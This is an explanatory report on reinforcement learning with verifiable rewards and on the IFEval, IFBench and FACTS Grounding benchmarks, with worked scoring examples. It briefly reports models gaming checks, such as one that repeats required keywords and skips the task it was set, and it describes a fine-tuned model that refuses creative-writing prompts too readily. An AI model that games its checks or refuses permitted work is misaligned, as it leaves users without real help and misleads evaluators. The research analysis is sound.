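# Measuring instruction-following and factual grounding in reinforcement-learning-tuned language models

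## How models are tuned with correctness rewards, and what else users need from them

A language model is a program that reads text and continues it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict ordinary text, which usually takes most of the computing time. Later stages, together called post-training, turn it into an assistant that answers requests. Since 2025, a large part of post-training has been reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with known answers, especially in mathematics. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program compares each result with an answer key, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

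Few users bring competition math problems to an assistant. They more often want a letter under 200 words, a summary that adds nothing to the report they pasted in, or a correct date. Training on mathematics may improve or worsen a model's handling of these requests. Researchers measure the effect with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. Three benchmarks cover much of what these users need. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow written constraints. FACTS Grounding uses language models to judge whether a document supports an answer. AlpacaEval reports how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, with a correction for length.

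### From base model to assistant

A base model is one that has only learned to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model correctly supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, online gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. This continuation is reasonable if the aim is to resemble a web page, but it is a poor answer to a question.

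The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) hired 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for a set of about 13,000 training prompts. More recently, *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon recipe for post-training, used nine million examples from 17 public datasets and no newly commissioned human writing. Other language models had produced many of the answers. The model learns only from the assistant's side of each conversation, because the training code masks out the user's words.

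Imitation requires someone to write a good answer. Recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one, and RL from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank several answers to the same prompt, trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings, and then used RL to train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Many developers now replace the reward model and RL with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify, whereas SFT teaches format and the basics of following instructions.

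RL with correctness rewards, usually abbreviated RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), is the newest stage and comes last in the textbook order. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) followed this order for the reasoning model in *Olmo 3*, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained it with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR.

Other developers order the stages differently. Chang and colleagues train on mathematics and code straight after SFT and leave RLHF until last, because a preference reward is easier to exploit than an answer key and they wanted the model to spend as little time as possible training against it. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar plan, with three stages of almost entirely verifiable reasoning before a final stage for chat, style and instruction following. The Chinese company DeepSeek alternated SFT and RL twice. In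 *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a small SFT stage precedes reasoning RL, a second SFT stage reuses the best outputs of that RL, and a second RL stage adds preference rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026) treats such loops as the same pipeline run twice, with imitation before reinforcement. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the RL-Zero variants of Olmo 3 skipped SFT and went directly from base model to RL.

Models "trained with RLVR" can go through their training stages in quite different orders. In one recipe, training on mathematics comes after the model has been trained to be pleasant and follow instructions, and may undo some of that training. In another, a later stage may repair the damage before the model is released. Chang and colleagues point out that no order protects earlier gains, because every later stage changes the same parameters.

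### What the objective rewards

In RLVR, a verifier replaces the learned reward model. The verifier is a program that checks answers by fixed rules. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) lists three types: answer checkers, rule-based evaluators and executable tests. For math problems, the prompt specifies where to put the final answer, such as in a box. The verifier compares that answer with the answer key and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

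Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, set the objectives of RLHF and RLVR side by side. In RLHF the model reads a prompt $x$, writes a response $y$, and receives a score from the reward model. In RLVR it usually writes a chain of thought $z$ first, the reasoning text that precedes the final answer, and the score depends on whether $y$ equals the key $y^*$. With the optional penalty added, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that maximise

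$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\}\Big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ is the model's probability distribution over possible outputs. $\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\}$ is 1 when the answer matches the key and 0 otherwise, so the first term is the model's average chance of answering a training problem correctly. The chain of thought $z$ is not scored separately, so a muddled derivation that ends in the right answer gets the same reward as a clean one.

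The second term uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one model's output probabilities have moved from another's:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(o\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $o$ is an output, and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a copy of the model from before RL. Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two possible next words, and the trained model splits it 90 to 10. The divergence is $0.9\ln 1.8+0.1\ln 0.2$, or about 0.37. It would be zero if the probabilities had not changed. A larger $\beta$ penalizes changes from the reference model more heavily, whether they are good or bad.

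This penalty is the only part of the objective that addresses how a model responds, apart from whether its answer is correct. Because the penalty is averaged over the training prompts, it keeps the model close to its old behaviour on mathematics problems, but nothing in the formula measures how the model's letters and summaries change.

Developers often weaken the penalty or leave it out. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) set $\beta$ at 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps. Many implementations set $\beta$ to zero, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's RL stage had no KL penalty either. KL divergence can also be used to measure the effects of training. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*,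 Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compute it after training to see how far a model has drifted from its base model.

### One step of GRPO

This objective is commonly optimized with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an extra network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO does not need that network because it samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

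Take the problem "Find the remainder of $7^{100}$ on division by 5", whose answer is 1. The model writes eight attempts. Two of them end in 1 and the other six end in something else, so the verifier returns two rewards of 1 and six of 0. The mean reward is 0.25. The standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times(0.75)^2+6\times(0.25)^2}{8}}=\sqrt{0.1875}\approx 0.433$$

Each answer then receives an advantage, which is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the standard deviation:

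$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

For a right answer this comes to $0.75/0.433$, about +1.73. For a wrong one it is $-0.25/0.433$, about −0.58. (The division by eight under the root follows the definition in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Software that divides by seven instead gives about +1.62 and −0.54.)

The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two right answers and lowers it for the tokens in the six wrong ones. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a filler phrase gets as much credit as the decisive line of algebra. The original version of the algorithm also divides by the answer's length, so it lowers the probability of each token less in a long wrong answer than in a short wrong one.

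A clipping rule keeps any single update from going too far. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. GRPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token in a right answer stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by a fifth. The setting varies widely, and *DeepSeek-R1* used $\varepsilon=10$ in its first RL stage, which lets the probability rise to eleven times its earlier value. After the update, the model writes answers to new prompts and the cycle repeats. This training is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it has sampled itself. SFT on a stronger model's answers is off-policy.

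If only one answer in eight is right, its advantage rises to about +2.65, so rare successes are reinforced most strongly. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) stresses. Chang and colleagues therefore remove prompts that the model already solves and, in most stages, those it never solves.

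### What the reward leaves out

Suppose the prompt about $7^{100}$ had also asked for an explanation of at most 60 words, suitable for a twelve-year-old. A 600-word answer in the language of group theory, or a rude answer, would still get +1.73 if it had a 1 in the box. The verifier doesn't check length or tone, and it can't check claims against a document because the problem came without one.

This reward discourages abstention, which means declining to answer because the information is missing or unknown. "I am not sure" contains no correct result, so it earns 0, the same as a confident mistake. A blind guess among the five possible remainders would earn 0.2 on average. Under this reward, guessing is never worse than abstaining and is usually better.

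RLVR does not necessarily ruin these things. A habit that the reward ignores may survive, particularly if it is unrelated to getting the answer right. It may also drift if the right answers in a group happen to be longer or more assertive than the wrong ones, since the update reinforces whatever the right answers have in common. Theory does not settle which happens.

Developers can also reward more than correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a format reward, weighted equally with the accuracy reward, for placing the reasoning between designated tags. This format serves the developer's software more than any user. When the chain of thought mixed English with Chinese, DeepSeek added another reward for the share of words in the target language. A program can check a word count as easily as a numerical answer, and Ettinger and colleagues trained one RL-Zero variant on precise instruction following.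 The omissions described above come from checking only mathematical answers, and a different verifier would miss different things.

### Three needs that come apart

In Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 sample of requests to OpenAI's models, 45.6% were for generating text, such as a story, and 11.2% were for brainstorming. Open questions made up 12.4%, and summaries, questions about a supplied text and extraction together made up 8.7%. The sample is old and predates ChatGPT, but few of the requests could have been graded with an answer key like those used for math problems.

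Instruction following means doing what the user asks, including meeting any constraints (requirements on the answer's form or content). For example, if a user asks for four rivers in alphabetical order with no commentary, a model that adds an introduction has not followed the instructions.

An answer is grounded if the document supplied with the request supports every factual claim in it. If a clinic's leaflet lists only weekday opening hours, an answer that adds Saturday hours is ungrounded, even if the clinic does open on Saturdays. Ouyang and colleagues used the term "closed-domain" for tasks like this, where the output should contain only information found in the input.

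Closed-book factuality is whether a model answers factual questions correctly from memory, without a document or search tool. For example, a model passes if it answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia.

One example can show the difference between correctness, instruction-following and factual grounding. Suppose a user supplies a document that says "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899", a misprint for 1889, and asks for an answer of at most six words to the question of when the tower opened.

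| Answer | Keeps to six words | Grounded in the document | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1899." | yes | yes | no |
| "It opened in 1889." | yes | no | yes |
| "The Eiffel Tower opened in the year 1899." | no | yes | no |
| "It opened in 1889, the year of the Paris World's Fair." | no | no | yes |

If the document were removed, the question would test closed-book factuality and the right answer would be 1889. Because the document is supplied, a grounding benchmark has to score 1899 higher. A verifier with 1889 as its answer key would give full marks to both the second and fourth answers.

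The columns also need different graders. A verifier can check the first by counting. The second is harder to automate because an answer can paraphrase its source in many ways, so researchers use a judge model, a language model that grades or compares other models' answers. Judge models can be biased, and *DeepSeek-R1* describes some precautions. To build training pairs for its helpfulness reward, DeepSeek had a model compare two answers four times, in random order, because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first. It averaged the four verdicts and discarded pairs without a clear winner. It also kept the preferred and rejected answers at comparable lengths across the dataset, so that the reward model would not learn to favour long answers.

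## IFEval: checking written constraints by program

IFEval tests only requirements that a program can check, like the word limit in the Eiffel Tower example. Zhou, Lu and colleagues at Google introduced it in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) because human graders were slow and expensive and judge models made errors. It became the most popular test of precise instruction following, according to Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025). Developers still report IFEval scores in 2026.

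### From a constraint to a program

The dataset has 541 prompts. Each contains a task, such as writing an email, and one to three constraints. The constraints come in 25 types, which Zhou and colleagues sorted into nine groups.

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Use the word "harbour" three times |
| Language | 1 | Answer entirely in Hindi |
| Length | 4 | Write at least 300 words |
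| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript that starts with "P.S." |
| Detectable format | 6 | Write exactly four bullet points |
| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request, then answer it |
| Letter case | 3 | Use only lowercase letters |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with a given phrase |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

Zhou and colleagues appended one to three random constraints to each base prompt. Because random combinations can produce impossible requests, they used a language model to find the illogical prompts and then removed them. They used the model again to reword the remaining prompts, so that the benchmark would not favor models that handle one stock wording well. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

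The dataset records each constraint as a type with its settings, for example "number of words, at least, 300", so the grading program can check an answer without interpreting the prompt. For this constraint, the program counts the words in the answer and compares the total with 300. For a ban on commas, it searches the text for a comma. There is no partial credit, so a 299-word answer fails just as a 10-word answer does.

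Even counting involves choices. Splitting a text at spaces to count words works for English but not for Chinese, which has no spaces between words. Xiao, Ni and colleagues (2026) wrote separate length checks for the two languages in *MM-IFEval-Pro*, a test for models that also read images.

A good answer can also fail on a technicality. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts this sentence in bold, the text contains extra asterisks and no longer matches exactly. They call the plain check strict and add a loose check, which tries three changes to the answer:

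- removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic text
- deleting the first line, which is often something like "Sure, here it is:"
- deleting the last line, which is often something like "Hope it helps."

The program applies these changes singly, in pairs and all together. With the unchanged answer, that makes $2^3=8$ versions. If $\mathrm{strict}(r,c)$ is 1 when answer $r$ satisfies constraint $c$ and 0 otherwise, then

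$$\mathrm{loose}(r,c)=\max_{t=1,\dots,8}\ \mathrm{strict}(T_t(r),c)$$

where $T_t(r)$ is the $t$-th version of the answer. A loose score can never be lower than the strict one. It also forgives some real violations, since an answer that is slightly over a word limit may pass once its first line is gone. Zhou and colleagues therefore present it as a complement to the strict score.

The formula also picks the best version separately for each constraint. Suppose a prompt asks for a poem entirely in lowercase, with a title in double angle brackets. If the model puts a capitalised title on the first line, the unchanged answer passes the title check, and the version without its first line passes the lowercase check. No single version satisfies both constraints, but the prompt still counts as a loose pass.

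### Four scores from the same answers

Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which the answer satisfies every constraint. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all constraints that the answers satisfy. (Zhou and colleagues call each constraint an instruction.) For $N$ prompts, where prompt $i$ has $k_i$ constraints and $s_{ij}$ is 1 if the answer satisfies constraint $j$,

$$\text{prompt-level}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{k_i}s_{ij}\qquad\qquad\text{instruction-level}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j s_{ij}}{\sum_i k_i}$$

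Each can use strict or loose checks, which makes four scores.

Suppose a model receives three prompts. The first asks for a dinner invitation that ends with "Bring a coat", and the model ends with those words in bold. The second asks for reasons to visit Lisbon in exactly three bullet points without commas, and the model complies. The third asks for a poem about the sea in lowercase, with at least 100 words and the word "tide". The model opens with "Sure! Here is your poem:" and then writes 70 words in lowercase, including "tide".

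| Prompt | Constraint | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | Finish with "Bring a coat" | fail | pass |
| Lisbon | Exactly three bullet points | pass | pass |
| Lisbon | No commas | pass | pass |
| Poem | At least 100 words | fail | fail |
| Poem | Include "tide" | pass | pass |
| Poem | Lowercase only | fail | pass |

Under strict checks, the model satisfies three of six constraints (50%) but only one of three prompts in full (33%). Under loose checks, the same answers satisfy five constraints (83%) and two prompts (67%).

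Real models show the same spread. In the original 2023 results, now only of historical interest, GPT-4 scored 76.9% at prompt level and 83.6% at instruction level under strict checks, and 79.3% and 85.4% under loose ones. The same four scores for PaLM 2 S, a weaker Google model, ranged from 43.1% to 59.1%. The gap between prompt-level and instruction-level scores tends to be wider for weaker models because a response must satisfy every constraint to pass at prompt level. A model that satisfied each constraint independently with probability 0.9 would pass a three-constraint prompt 73% of the time, compared with 22% if the probability were 0.6.

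Papers differ in which of the four scores they report. *VerIF* (2025) reports only prompt-level strict accuracy. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports both strict scores, and *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) reports all four. Others report a single figure without specifying which score it is.

This makes it risky to compare IFEval scores from different papers. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) reports strict scores of 34.9% at prompt level and 45.4% at instruction level for the same model. GPT-4's strict instruction-level score in 2023 was 83.6%. A model with a strict prompt-level score of 80% would look worse beside that figure, even though its score would be three points higher than GPT-4's at prompt level.

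Scores also depend on generation settings. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* uses the default settings of a public leaderboard, which cap each output at 1,280 tokens. A model that writes a long chain of thought could reach that cap before starting its answer. Evaluators also need to remove the chain of thought before running the checks, or the reasoning could push a 60-word answer over a 100-word limit. Either problem could be mistaken for damage from RL, which often makes a model's reasoning longer.

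### Passing without answering the request

A user might ask for an explanation of how to claim travel expenses, in exactly three bullet points, with the words "receipt" and "deadline" and no commas. A reply with the bullets "receipt", "deadline" and "receipt before deadline" would pass every check without explaining anything. A clear and accurate explanation with one comma would fail the prompt.

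Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) point out in *LIFT* that IFEval does not score the main task. An ordinary assistant rarely meets the constraints while ignoring the task, so a high score usually comes with real answers. Answers that ignore the task become more likely when developers use the same checks as a training reward. Pyatkin and colleagues print an answer from one such model that repeats the required keywords over and over instead of solving a problem about flower prices.

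Even a model with a degenerate strategy can score well above zero on IFEval, because some constraints are easy to satisfy by accident, such as a ban on commas in a short answer. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 17.55 for one such model, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The same paper cites a finding that IFEval scores can drop by up to 61.8% when researchers reorder or rephrase the instructions. If so, high scores may partly reflect familiarity with IFEval's wording, even though Zhou and colleagues worked to vary it.

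### A loss that came from refusals

A model can also lose points on IFEval without getting worse at following constraints. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) wanted to reduce factual errors after SFT. Their method, Recall Rewrite, removes from the training answers any claims the base model can't consistently recall. If too little remains for a useful answer, the rewritten example may be a refusal. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 3,468 ordinary examples and another on the rewritten versions.

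The ordinary copy scored 57.5% on IFEval at prompt level, and the Recall Rewrite copy scored 54.3%. Refusals accounted for the whole difference. Becker and colleagues read the individual answers and found that the Recall Rewrite copy had refused 30 of the 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. On the remaining prompts the two models were level, at 56.3% and 56.5%.

Some refusals also seem to have passed. A score of 54.3% means about 294 passes. If all 30 refusals had failed, those passes would have come from the other 511 prompts, for a score of 57.5% on them. The reported score on those 511 prompts is about a point lower, which leaves roughly six passes for the refusals. This is plausible because a refusal such as "I can't help with that" satisfies an instruction to use no commas.

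The lower overall score is fair, because a refusal doesn't help someone who wanted a poem. But the problem is that the model refuses too readily, and more training on word counts would not fix that. Without the individual answers, a reader could easily have concluded that the model had lost the ability to follow constraints.

### Unseen constraints: IFBench

IFEval's 25 constraint types have been public since 2023, and many developers generate training data from the same list. Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test whether models can also follow constraints that aren't on it. They wrote 58 new types, including a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, a French word at every $N$th position, and a minimum number of different people's names. They attached these to 300 held-out prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and had people check that each constraint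 suited its task. IFBench also has strict and loose scores. In its multi-turn version, the model receives an answer to the task and has to rewrite it to meet a constraint.

Scores on IFBench were far lower at first. In 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50%. Tülu 3 8B, an open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, learning its particular constraint types rather than the general skill. The gap alone can't establish this, because they deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench, and a model not specially trained for IFEval would probably score lower on IFBench too. Their training experiments are better evidence. As they added more of IFEval's constraint types to the training data, IFEval scores rose, while IFBench scores changed less.

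By 2026 the best models had closed much of the gap. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, published these results with its Qwen3.5 models, without specifying which of the four IFEval scores it used:

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.0 | 76.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 93.9 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 93.4 | 76.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 87.8 | 51.7 |

A model that scores 95% on IFEval can improve by at most five points. If this is a prompt-level score, those five points represent 27 prompts, and a one-point difference between two models is five or six prompts, which sampling error could easily produce. IFBench separates models that score similarly on IFEval. For example, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B-A22B are about one point apart on IFEval but 17 points apart on IFBench.

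IFBench leaves models more room to improve, though perhaps less than it appears from the scores. In May 2026, Ai2 (2026), the institute behind the benchmark, published an interview with Declan Jackson of the testing company Artificial Analysis about why IFBench had not saturated. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its main index "due to saturation", because it no longer separated the leading models well enough. Grok 4.20 had the top score in May, at 82.9%. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page listed Grok 4.3 first, with 83.3%. The best score was still about 17 points below 100%, but it had barely moved in six months. Some of the remaining prompts may be very hard, or their checks may reject reasonable answers.

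Other strong models had much more room to improve. In the May figures, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although Opus 4.7 was near the top of the company's general index. Jackson said that labs train heavily for coding and tool use, which rarely improves precise instruction following. If he is right, there is little reason to expect training on mathematics to improve IFBench scores much either.

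### Instructions that go against training habits

Most IFEval constraints fit the way assistants normally write. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), from ByteDance and several Chinese universities, tests requests that conflict with habits models learn in SFT. Its 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, fall into eight categories. Some questions ask for code without comments, text with deliberate flaws, or a wrong answer to a simple factual question. Others ask for advice on several points without bullet points, lists or paragraph breaks.

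A program can't check most of this, so the benchmark uses judge models. The first judge agreed with human experts on 88% of a set of test answers. Choosing a different judge for each category and improving the prompts raised agreement to 98%. The developers picked the judges for their accuracy in this validation, so agreement on new answers may be somewhat lower.

The best English score in the 2025 results was 75.7%, from OpenAI's o3-high, and the lowest was 30.4%. The ranking also differed from IFEval's. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0 on deliberately incorrect answers, while o3-mini scored 93.9%. The version of Qwen3-235B that writes a chain of thought scored higher on deliberately incorrect answers than the version without one (58.4% against 21.9%), but much lower on "question correction" (5.9% against 34.8%). The two versions also differ in other ways, so these scores can't isolate the effect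 of reasoning.

*Inverse IFEval* acknowledges that many of its requests have little practical use and compares them to IQ-test puzzles. *Harness-IF* (2026) finds a smaller effect of the same kind in a more practical setting, coding agents that have to obey a project's rules. All 12 model builds scored 3.6 to 7.4 points lower on rules that opposed their default behaviour than on the full set. GPT-5.5, for example, followed 83.1% of all rules and 77.0% of those that opposed its defaults.

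### Judged content and longer conversations

LIFT addresses the problem with the three-bullet reply about expenses. Goldstein and colleagues ask a model to draft a document on a given topic, usually from an outline, and attach each constraint to one section. For example, the section on the history of an ice hockey tournament might have to be in German and mention the first official tournament. A program checks the language, and a judge model checks the content. An answer that satisfies only the formatting constraints scores close to zero. However, the judge is a less reliable grader than a program. Its F1 score against human annotations was 0.73, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

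Applying constraints to sections also changes how the models rank. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 when each constraint applied to one section, the highest of the nine main models. When constraints applied to the whole document, as they do in IFEval, it averaged 0.71 and ranked fifth.

Real users also add requirements as a conversation goes on. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 1,245 conversations of 4 to 10 user turns and spread one to three IFBench constraints across each. Only the final answer is scored, and it has to satisfy every constraint. To exclude impossible tasks, they kept a conversation only if a strong model succeeded in at least one of eight attempts.

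The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of these tasks, and the average was 25.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had scored 77.1% on IFBench itself in Ai2's May figures. The two tests differ in their mix of constraints as well as their format, so the gap can't be attributed to the conversations alone. Xu and colleagues found no detectable effect of conversation length between four and ten turns, and models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones. The number of constraints mattered more. With three constraints, most models' pass rates fell to about a third of their single-constraint rates. For a model that passes 41% of single-constraint tasks, that is about 14%. If failures were independent, it would be about 7%, so failures probably cluster on the same tasks, or the filter removed the hardest combinations.

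Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B's score here from 22.3% to 37.6%. Xu and colleagues ran most open models with reasoning off and the proprietary ones with it on, so their main ranking does not compare the two groups fairly.

Another 1,471 tasks in ComplexIF use rubrics, lists of yes-or-no criteria, for requirements such as tone, audience or persona, and judge models decide whether most of these criteria are met. Claude Opus 4.6 came first, but it had also written the tasks, supplied the successful attempts that kept them in the benchmark, and served as one of the three judges. Switching judges moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points but barely changed the order of the models. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend checking format constraints by program and, when a judge model grades the answers, relying on the ranking more than the absolute scores.

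## FACTS Grounding: judging whether an answer is supported by its document

In FACTS Grounding, judge models read each answer alongside the document that is supposed to support it. Google DeepMind (2024) launched the benchmark in December 2024, with a leaderboard on Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A second version of the benchmark with new judges came out a year after the launch.

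### The task

Each prompt combines a document, a user's request and a system instruction, which is text that a developer places ahead of the user's message, in this case telling the model to use only the document. The documents average 2,500 tokens, and the longest have 32,000, roughly 24,000 English words. They come from the web and cover fields such as finance, law, medicine and retail. In one prompt, the document describes a window-washing robot, and the user asks how such robots work and what they mean for people who wash windows for a living.

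Hired writers produced the 1,719 prompts in the final set. Anyone can download 860 of them. The other 859 are private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test.

Jacovi and colleagues told the writers to avoid requests that needed creative writing, expert knowledge, mathematics, logical reasoning or interpretation of the author's tone. They checked every prompt by hand and removed those that broke the rules. These exclusions help in studying the side effects of training on mathematics, because a model can't raise its score by solving harder problems. A change in the score more likely comes from how the model uses documents or how much it writes.

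Models may have seen some of the documents during pretraining. Jacovi and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the requests are new and all the leading models trained on web text. Familiarity with a topic can even hurt a model if it adds true facts from memory, like "1889" in the Eiffel Tower example.

### From verdicts to a score

Each judge labels the whole answer as grounded or not, and one unsupported claim makes it ungrounded. For two of the three original judges, the best instructions had the judge mark each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support (a greeting, for example), and quote the passage behind each supported sentence.

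Longer answers are more likely to fail under this rule. Suppose a document supports each of a model's claims with probability 0.98, independently of the others. An answer with 10 claims would be fully grounded 82% of the time, and an answer with 40 claims only 45% of the time. A model that starts writing longer answers could therefore lose many points even if each claim is as likely to be supported as before.

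A model could also score well by writing very little. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who supplies a company's financial report and asks for the main reasons revenue fell in the third quarter. The model replies, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The report supports this sentence, but the sentence gives none of the reasons the user asked for. If grounding were the only test, this reply would score higher than a detailed summary with one mistake.

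The judges therefore also check whether each answer addresses the request. An answer that fails to do so is "ineligible" and counts as wrong, however well grounded it is. In version 1, each judge read the answer alongside a baseline answer and reported no issues, minor issues or major issues with instruction following. An answer was ineligible only if all three judges found major issues.

For $N$ answers and $J$ judges, let $g_{ij}$ be 1 if judge $j$ labels answer $i$ grounded and 0 otherwise, and let $e_i$ be 1 if the answer is eligible and 0 otherwise. Then

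$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e_i\,g_{ij}\right)$$

Suppose two judges read four answers to the question about revenue:

| Answer | Judge A | Judge B | Eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full summary, all from the report | grounded | grounded | yes |
| Full summary plus one detail from memory | grounded | not grounded | yes |
| "The company faced challenges" | grounded | grounded | no |
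| Summary with an invented sales figure | not grounded | not grounded | yes |

Before the eligibility check, judge A's rate is 75% and judge B's is 50%, for an average of 62.5%. Counting the evasive answer as wrong lowers the rates to 50% and 25%, so the final score is 37.5%. Because the score averages the judges' rates instead of taking a vote on each answer, an answer they disagree on, such as the second one, earns half a point.

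In the first published results, which are now out of date, the eligibility check lowered the nine models' scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points. It also reversed the order of the top two, Gemini 1.5 Flash and an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The check probably catches only the worst evasions. Jacovi and colleagues tested it on 450 answers that people had labelled, and each judge appears to have missed between 63% and 81% of the ineligible ones. These figures assume that "positive" in the paper's error rates means "ineligible", which best fits the small loss of points. An answer was ruled ineligible only if all three judges agreed, so the check could catch no more than the most lenient judge did, about 19% of the ineligible answers. Jacovi and colleagues chose this rule to keep the focus on grounding.

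FACTS Grounding is a correspondingly weak test of format. One of its system instructions requires headed sections with exactly three bullet points each. An answer with four bullet points instead of three would fail IFEval's check, but it would probably lose no points here.

### Testing the judges

In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) kept all the prompts for version 2 but replaced the original judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They also slightly reworded the judges' instructions.

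They chose the new judges by comparing candidates with human ratings of 320 answers. For each candidate they report recall, the share of grounded answers that the judge passes, and precision, the share of passed answers that are grounded. From these figures we can work out how many answers each judge got right and wrong, if about 252 of the 320 were grounded and 68 were not. (The printed ratio of grounded to ungrounded answers, 79:19, doesn't add up to 100, but these counts reproduce the reported accuracies.) Gemini 2.5 Flash has a recall of 83.33%, so it passed 210 of the 252 grounded answers. Its precision is 85.71%, so it passed 245 answers in all, 35 of which must have been ungrounded.

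The same arithmetic works for GPT-5, for the older judges on the same answers, and for GPT-5 with the old instructions:

| Judge | Instructions | Grounded: passed | Grounded: rejected | Ungrounded: passed | Ungrounded: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | version 2 | 210 | 42 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-5 | version 2 | 183 | 69 | 22 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | version 1 | 234 | 18 | 49 | 19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | version 1 | 249 | 3 | 58 | 10 |
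| GPT-4o | version 1 | 223 | 29 | 48 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | version 1 | 198 | 54 | 49 | 19 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash misses about half of the ungrounded answers. GPT-5 misses about a third, but it also rejects more than a quarter of the grounded ones. Most of each judge's rejections are wrong according to the human raters (42 of 75 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 69 of 115 for GPT-5). The raters may have overlooked real errors in some of these answers, since checking every claim against a long document is tedious. Even so, a rejection by either judge is weak evidence that a particular answer contains an unsupported claim.

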